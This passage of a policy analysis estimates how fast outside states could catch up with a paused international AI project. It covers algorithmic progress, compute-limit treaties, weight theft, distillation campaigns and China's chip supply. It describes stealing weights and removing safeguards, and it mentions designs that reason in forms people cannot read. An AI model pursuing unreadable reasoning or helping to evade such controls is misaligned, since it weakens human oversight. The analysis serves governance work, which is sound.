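Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method gets the same result with half the calculations, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute on the same chips.

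Suppose the project trained a model with C FLOP, and an outsider can afford only a fraction f of that. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, so after t years the same capability takes C/gᵗ. The outsider reaches it when fC = C/gᵗ, which gives a catch-up time of

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

An outsider with 1/400 of the project's compute, a plausible size for a covert program, takes about 5.5 years to catch up if g is 3, 3.3 years if g is 6, 2.2 years if g is 16 and 1.5 years if g is 60.

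Because of the logarithm, even large cuts to the outsider's stock of chips cause relatively small delays, especially when methods improve quickly. Cutting its share from 1/400 to 1/4,000 delays it by about two years if g is 3, but by less than seven months if g is 60.

The formula counts only better methods. If the outsider spends the same amount of money each year and chips keep doubling in value for money every two years, the 5.5 years shrink to about 4.1. (Export controls might prevent it from buying chips at the market price.)

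### How fast methods have improved

The rate of 3 is a historical estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared results from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. It fitted an equation in which prediction errors fall as models and training datasets grow, and in which a given model size or dataset counts for more each year. It found that the compute needed for a given level of error halved every 8.4 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

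The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, partly because researchers tended to adopt better methods and bigger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, which have made models much more useful.

More recent estimates use tests of ability instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they compared models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. Within these families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm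 of compute. Frontier models also gained 0.297 points a year that their compute did not explain. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

On this scale, an outsider with equally good methods but 1/400 of the project's compute would be about one point behind, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Twelve models are a weak basis for the figure of 6. The LLaMA 2 family alone would give 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone would give 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a similar method and estimates 3.5. It measures capability by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, and its confidence interval, converted to yearly factors, runs from about 2 to 37.

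The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. For each level of capability, it takes every model from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

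The rates for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000, and some rest on a few weeks of data. In the comments on the full post, a critic called the method unreliable for this reason and added that newer models may do well partly because developers train them for the tests. Newer "reasoning" models also do more calculation per answer, so higher running costs offset part of the saving in training. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The critic agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up and forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

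| Estimate | Yearly factor g | Range | Catch-up time with 1/400 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 5.5 years (3.2 to 10) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | 4.7 years (1.7 to 9) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 3.3 years (1.5 to never) |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2 years (1.1 to 8.6) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an informed guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that puts the rate at about 4 in 2025, close to the lower estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

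The gap between MIRI's figures and the others may partly reflect a real advantage for later developers, who know that a result is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can use distillation. An outsider with all these advantages could catch up at the faster rates. For an outsider that learns nothing from the project, a rate of 3 to 6 is a better starting point, and even that may be too high. But some of the gap probably comes from the tests themselves, so the difference between 5.5 years and 2.2 is an optimistic estimate of how much time secrecy would gain.

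### What an outsider needs besides chips

The formula assumes that the outsider gets better methods as soon as anyone finds them, but in practice it may get them late or not at all. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep methods secret, the methods spread mainly through employees changing jobs, leaks or independent discovery. If the outsider's methods are always two years out of date, its catch-up time is two years longer, whatever the value of g.

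An outsider may also need the project's data. According to Epoch AI, most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, which an outsider would still lack after reading every published paper.

Another difficulty is that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of 10, or less than a factor of 100 after adding published estimates for others. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated a reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, although they noted that they saw no gain that large in their data.

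Scale seems to explain much of the discrepancy. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gives an advantage of about 350-fold, even without later refinements. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is a long one, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

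The need for large training runs would limit a university more than a state. The large gains in this extrapolation appear at about 10²² FLOP, and 1/400 of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 is above that, at 5 × 10²² FLOP. A state with that much compute could use most of the methods known today, though the next important method might help only in much larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that past rates of progress predict future ones poorly. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. If most progress comes from a few major design changes, an outsider might stall for years and then catch up suddenly, so a forecast that assumes steady progress could be too early or too late.

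An outsider that has to find its own methods faces a harder problem, since research also uses compute. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of innovation,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. A larger β means that each further percentage gain becomes harder to find. In the long run, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing, and when compute growth halves, so does the growth of efficiency.

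This would be very bad news for a covert program with a fixed stock of chips. Solving the equation with constant E gives

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βrt)^(1/β),

where r is the initial growth rate. Suppose, generously, that the program starts by improving its methods at the historical rate of 3 a year, so that r is ln 3, and take an invented β of 0.5. After five years its methods are 14 times as efficient. They would have been 243 times as efficient at a constant rate. The 400-fold gain it needs takes about 35 years instead of 5.5.

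That is close to the worst case for the outsider. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input to research, partly because this simplifies the analysis, but they also cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers' labor about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers found about half of the innovations behind two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents. A covert program could easily hide that many chips, but it would need more to find out which ideas still work in large runs, since many promising ones do not.

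Skilled people are scarce too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier development. That constraint may weaken if AI systems take over most of the research, because an outsider with a capable model could then run as many copies as its chips allow. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of runaway progress from their model.

An outsider with the same 1/400 of compute would thus take from less than two years to several decades to catch up, depending mostly on what it learns from others. The time also depends on the target. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. At a rate of 3, the formula gives less than four years for the same share, but only to match an existing model. A hidden program aiming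 for an intelligence explosion would have to go beyond existing models, and it could not learn how from others.

### What a pause does to the lead

Falling costs help the leader as well as its followers. Each year, a given level of performance requires less spending, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of spending also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the leader. If everyone has the same methods, the leader can stay ahead even while its older capabilities spread. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a developer that kept its training compute constant would still improve by about 0.3 points a year, while the frontier has been advancing by 0.55 points a year.

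If the joint project pauses, it stops gaining from the performance effect, but developers outside it still benefit from the access effect. The pause puts a ceiling on the project's own performance. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar in fields where performance has a natural ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and smaller developers could catch up.

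Suppose the joint project pauses for two years, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year. An outsider with 1/400 of the compute used for the paused model could then do what would have taken 36 times as much compute when the pause began, or about 1/11 of the paused model's compute. If the project stayed paused, the outsider would catch up about 3.3 years after the pause began.

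How far the outsider can catch up during a pause depends on what the project pauses. If the project stops training stronger models but continues its research on methods, after two years it could train a model with 36 times the effective compute of its last one. Even if the outsider had learned all the same methods, it would still be a factor of 400 behind what the project could build.

This latent lead is hard to use. Training and testing the new model would take months, and the project paused because it did not yet trust systems of that strength. In the delay rule, a latent lead does not lower h, the chance that an outsider reaches the withheld capability first, but it might lower D, the damage if one does. For instance, the project could use its better methods to make models at the permitted level cheaper and run more of them to look for software flaws before an attacker finds them. Pilz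 and colleagues think stronger models may help with defense in this way but doubt that it works in every field. In biology, even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Continued research also gives outsiders more to steal. If the project stopped its research on methods, outsiders would have to find new ones themselves, but the project would have no latent lead to fall back on. Whether the project should continue the research depends on how well it can keep its secrets.

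### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A treaty that limits training runs to a fixed number of FLOP becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer that obeys the limit could match R1 after 15 months. If it falls by a factor of 16, the developer could do so after six months.

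The lower threshold weakens in the same way. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, then after about four years a training run that needs no approval could produce a model as good as the best one the treaty allowed at the start, without breaking any rule. At 16-fold a year, this would take about 20 months.

To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by g every year. If g is 3, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years, which is less than the draft at first lets anyone use without asking. If g is 6, it would have to fall to about 10²⁰. Scher and colleagues therefore let the parties change the thresholds, as MAGIC would, and add restrictions on research to reduce g itself.

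Scher guesses that if such research became a crime, the total effort put into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10 percent would stretch the 15 months needed to match DeepSeek-R1 to more than 12 years. He calls the guess speculative, and progress might slow less than effort does, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. A government that runs its own covert program would also have little reason to fear prosecution.

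The limit on compute might slow research a little. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers who cannot run large experiments may overlook methods that help only at large scale, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a cap on compute growth directly slows the discovery of new methods. Neither effect is likely to stop progress completely while half of the useful ideas can be found using only a few chips.

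Enforcement becomes more intrusive as the limit falls. The draft already forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor even smaller clusters, including many that universities and ordinary businesses use for harmless work.

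## How a project's own work reaches outsiders

How soon an outsider catches up depends largely on what it can get from the project. It might steal a finished model, learn the methods behind one, train on the answers of a model the project has released, or read what the project publishes. No joint project exists yet, so the evidence comes from private companies, and much of it is their own account of what rivals did to them.

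### Stolen models

An outsider that steals a model's weights does not have to train the model. With 1/400 of the project's compute, it might otherwise have needed years to match the project, but now it needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than the project needed for training. It can also remove the model's safeguards. Theft of the weights is the worst leak for a project that is holding back a finished model for testing, because the outsider then has the withheld capability and further delay cannot keep the project ahead. The outsider does not learn from the weights how to build the next model, but a capable enough copy could help with that research.

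Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued to a US congressional commission in April that China had few reasons to steal AI until recently (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He thinks Chinese companies compete mainly on reach, by giving away cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. Their government may also fear hidden triggers in foreign models. But the best models can now find weaknesses in software, which makes them valuable to spies. Anthropic did not offer one of these models, Mythos, to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do.

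Lohn reasons that withholding a capability gives outsiders a stronger motive to steal it. This is awkward for a cautious project, although he gives no example of a stolen frontier model.

Model weights are hard to move unnoticed because the files are so large. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would cap the data leaving a research data center at about one megabyte per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days to transfer even if it used all of that bandwidth. The cap would not stop a researcher from memorizing a new training method and leaving with it.

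### Methods

An outsider can get a rival's methods by talking to its researchers, hiring them or breaking in. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach of a major AI company in which intruders took proprietary data.

Sometimes outsiders only need to learn that an idea works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about its methods. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 was enough to show competitors where to direct their effort. But according to a 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, DeepSeek trained R1 using capabilities it had extracted from American models. Both explanations may be partly right, so the four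 months are not a reliable measure of how fast ideas spread.

Some knowledge spreads slowly. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where heavy investment and practical manufacturing skill have kept the leaders ahead for decades. AI developers have practical know-how too, but Lohn warns that businesses are now digitizing such knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which makes it easier to steal.

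How much time stolen methods save depends on how much compute the thief has. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and reach an outsider two years late, and the outsider does no research of its own. With 1/400 of the project's compute, it would take about 7.5 years to match what the project can do today. Stealing today's methods once would not shorten that time, because the outsider needs methods that nobody has invented yet, and those would still arrive two years late. A steady leak that cut the delay to six months would shorten it to about six years. An outsider with as much compute as the project would need only the one theft, which would let it start training immediately instead of waiting two years.

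### Distillation

Distillation can give an outsider's model skills such as coding or step-by-step reasoning without the outsider having to work out how to teach them. The outsider must ask the model it is copying a very large number of questions, and it still needs chips and a base model to train. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

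In that February statement, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which it believes used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

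By September, Anthropic's list had grown to seven developers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for others, including 23 million for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain some of the increase since February. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model designs. If so, a released model can speed up an outsider's own research as well as supply answers to copy.

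OpenAI made a similar complaint on September 30, when it announced that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). The American agencies go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They also say that the $5.6 million training cost DeepSeek reported leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

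Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The Chinese government called the charges "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as common in the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the government has also promised countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to contain Chinese developers. The same article mentions the charge of a double standard, since American companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. The double standard bears on whether the complaint is fair, but has little to do with how much time distillation saves.

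Nobody outside the companies has verified the counts, and Anthropic has a stake in them. It supports export controls on chips and argues that people who overlook distillation mistake China's rapid progress for evidence that the controls are failing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

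Test scores also do not establish how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, compares the two countries' best models on Epoch AI's capability index. China was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November. The gap widened during 2025, when the agencies believe the campaigns were already under way. SCSP also credits Chinese engineers with advances of their own, and the index cannot separate these from copying. Lohn estimates that China usually trails by about half a year, but that estimate already includes any gains from distillation.

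Defenses seem to help somewhat. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report, another Chinese developer, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's most advanced model because it was too well protected and turned to an older one. Anonymous sources in the IBTimes UK article claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot moved on to OpenAI's models for the same reason. Developers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

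Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query. If a joint project releases only its older models, distillation can help outsiders approach the level of those models, but they need other methods to match the withheld model.

### Deliberate publication

When a developer publishes something, every outsider gets it at the same time, and the developer cannot take it back. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google published the transformer in 2017 and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to take the lead. A paper like that gives outsiders a method, but they still have to find their own chips and data.

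Publishing a model's weights saves outsiders as much work as stealing them would. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Companies evidently benefit from what their competitors publish, so a joint project might also learn from outsiders. But it would learn little from them about a capability it already has and is withholding.

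### Whether a joint project would leak more

A joint project might leak more than a company because more governments would have access to its work. Member states would want their own researchers and inspectors on the site, and the AI Futures Project expects that people who regularly come and go would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments. To take invented numbers, if each of 20 members had a 2 percent chance per year of leaking a particular secret, the chance that at least one leaked it in a given year would be 33 percent. The project would also combine several developers' best methods, so one well-placed spy could get all of them.

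Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the Manhattan Project's plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, had come to Los Alamos with the British delegation.

A joint project might leak less than AI companies do today. Lohn describes many American AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business often depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. A joint project could work at one guarded site. If it sold nothing, outsiders would have no public model to distill, and they could not turn to a less careful company with equally good models, at least among the members.

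But keeping models off the market would be expensive and would defeat the purpose of a partnership like the bridge powers'. A project that serves millions of businesses in its member states again exposes its models to distillation.

A guarded project would probably protect weights better than companies do, and limited release would reduce distillation. Neither measure would do much to keep methods from member governments. An excluded state might therefore learn less from a joint project than it now learns from companies, while a member running a covert program would learn more.

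### The transparency dilemma in Plan A

Members need to see one another's research to know that nobody is cheating, but anything they can inspect they can also copy. The AI Futures Project has compared several ways of handling this in Plan A, where American and Chinese auditors inspect each other's data centers. Three of them allow research to continue:

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | New methods that leak | Catch-up time |
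|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, which becomes public | about 67% | 8 years |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both sides approve, and staff who come and go | about 47% | 12 years |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models, but no researchers or auditors | about 14% | 39 years |

The percentages are the group's very rough guesses, and the group says its members are not security experts. Even total transparency does not reveal everything, because the weights and much of the training data stay inside the project.

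The catch-up times come from a separate calculation for an outsider with 1/400 of the project's compute. It assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the outsider gets only the leaked share of each year's improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. A real outsider would do some research of its own, so the 39-year figure in particular is too long.

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency, despite the leaks. One reason is that a country planning to cheat would have to fool everyone who looked at the records, which is much harder than fooling a small team of overworked auditors.

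Publication also removes the reward for secret discoveries. For example, many researchers value models that reason in readable text, because people can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. But each company has a motive to look for more powerful designs that reason in a form people cannot read, in case a rival finds one first. If all research is public, each company can see whether its rivals are looking for such designs, and it could not keep the advantage of one to itself.

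The group also considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert programs. If only company employees understand the latest research, governments have to rely on those employees for advice on regulating the companies they work for.

But a covert program can read the public research too. The group's members would therefore make most of their progress by adding compute and would limit new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak and spread. They would steer the remaining research toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that work only on a very large scale.

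If this slowed the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the outsider in the table would need about 22 years to catch up under total transparency, compared with 12 years under filtered transparency with unrestricted research. In this calculation, slowing the discovery of methods works better than hiding them, unless the hiding is almost complete.

The limit on new algorithms would be hard to enforce, because researchers can find many of them with only a few chips. It could also fail all at once if someone published a method that made dangerous AI possible on modest hardware, because every covert program would have it immediately. Secrecy would keep such a method from most of the world, but the American and Chinese governments would both learn it through mutual inspection, and either could use it in secret.

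If the agreement collapsed, former members would all have much the same methods, so their leads over one another would depend mostly on chips. There would also be far more chips to race with, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder" in a critique that *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes. The same page suggests a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms and would be easier to enforce. But a covert program's hidden chips would then be a larger share of the world's total, which would bring the program closer to the members.

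## What states outside the project could build alone

A state may be outside a joint project because the members exclude it, because it chose not to join, or because it has withdrawn. An allied project like Belfield's would exclude China at first. States that chose not to join can keep buying chips and renting computing power unless the project punishes them. A state that withdraws takes home researchers who know the project's current methods, and it may also seize project data centers on its territory.

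These differences can amount to years. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and a state has a tenth of the compute that the project used for its latest model. If the state has just withdrawn and keeps up with new methods, it needs about 2.1 years to match that model. If the project excluded it from the start and its methods are always two years out of date, it needs about 4.1 years. (A withdrawing state that copied the model's weights on its way out would not have to wait at all.)

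The United States would be the most damaging member to lose. It has received 72 percent of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, while China has about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent, so if the United States left, the project would probably fall behind it.

### What a state needs

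To train a frontier system, a state needs chips, electricity, researchers, money and experience of large training runs.

Electricity is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large country. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine the United States pooling 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant, but Berg and Ho expect chips to run short before power does. A smaller country would have more trouble supplying several gigawatts, since power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build.

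Spending is far more unequal. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud and internet companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Other countries have no companies spending on that scale.

The number of notable language models a country produces is one rough measure of its skill and experience. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives Epoch AI's counts for 2025, which appear below with the figures for chips and money.

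| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Leading chip designer's output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | no comparable figure |
| Investment by the largest technology companies in 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | no comparable figure |
| Notable language models in 2025 | 104 | 62 | South Korea 9, Europe 6, Britain 2 |

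Not all notable models are frontier models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute that went into frontier models.

Experience with large training runs is hard to buy. Berg and Ho point out that a developer has to do experiments and smaller trial runs before a huge training run. They suggest that this may help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more people than the company expected. A state attempting its first large run should expect worse delays.

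### China outside an allied project

If an allied project left China out, the present race would continue between two blocs. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee in April that China's best models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the lag is about 6.5 months and that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China.

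The lag is short for such a large difference in compute. In Heffernan's account of the institute's analysis, China would be about 13 months behind without distillation, which closes roughly half the gap. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. A 16-fold gap in compute then amounts to a lag of ln(16)/ln(12) years, or a little over 13 months. If methods improve sixfold, the lag is between 10 and 11 months.

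An allied project might therefore lead Chinese developers by about half a year in the models it sells, and by up to a year in a capability it withholds, since they could not distill it. The one-year figure is optimistic because methods could still leak.

The merger itself might add to the lead. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. At the growth rates above, that equals about seven months of growth. But China's chips are also divided among competing companies, and Beijing could respond with its own merger. It has already started a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity across public and private data centers, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025).

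It is not clear that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Chan says its goal is instead to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and public services. RAND reports a similar emphasis on industrial uses, though some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. If the government's priorities stayed as they are, an allied project would have less reason to fear that China would rush to build a dangerous system first. But an allied project whose declared purpose was to build such a system would give Beijing a strong reason to change its priorities.

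### How many chips China has and can make

Estimates of China's stock of chips vary widely. The bridge-power memo's figure of 231,000 H100-equivalents covers only the clusters in an Epoch AI database. Epoch AI's later work on smuggling implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts China's current capacity at 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese customers rent from foreign cloud providers.

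ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's AI computing capacity in two ways. One analyst added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague started from how much computing China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The agreement may be a coincidence, as the second analyst acknowledges. She estimated that about 558,000 H100-equivalents are needed, including 128,000 for training, and assumed that 20 percent of China's total stock is in use at any moment. If 30 percent were in use, the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million.

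China's own production of AI chips is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Chan cites figures showing that domestic chips had 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025 and that Huawei sold about half of these. Even if the other Chinese companies together matched Huawei's computing power, China would produce less than a tenth as much as Nvidia.

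The chips are also weak. Huawei's best has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC therefore fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. A Chinese laboratory has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

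For now, Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. Before new export controls took effect in December 2024, they stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, making those chips better suited to answering users' questions than to training models.

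Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's, if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Chan instead sees making advanced processors as the main bottleneck. This difference matters for controls on suppliers, because extra foreign memory would help Huawei much less if it could not make enough processors to use it.

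Chinese developers have also had trouble training on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips are no longer only a fallback for smaller models.

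### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the country's compute, or roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left the legal supply chain. These cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from one indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. After adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, Epoch AI arrives at 530,000 H100-equivalents.

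The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one probably sells. It gives 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, but the true share could be from 10 to 80 percent. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling.

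Other estimates offer only limited support because they share methods. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI says CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures into 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS method for its own second estimate.

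Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling worth about $3 billion.

Smuggling has probably shortened China's lag by less than these quantities suggest. If training compute is proportional to the total stock, losing a third of its chips would set China back by ln(1.5)/ln(12) years, or about two months. Epoch AI's low and high estimates give about one month and four months. Even perfect enforcement would therefore have given an allied project little extra time for caution.

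Chinese companies also rent capacity on American chips in foreign data centers, which is generally legal. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress expects this rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It would then be nearly a third of the compute available to China. A project that included the countries hosting these data centers could cut off this access almost immediately, whereas smuggled chips would stay in China.

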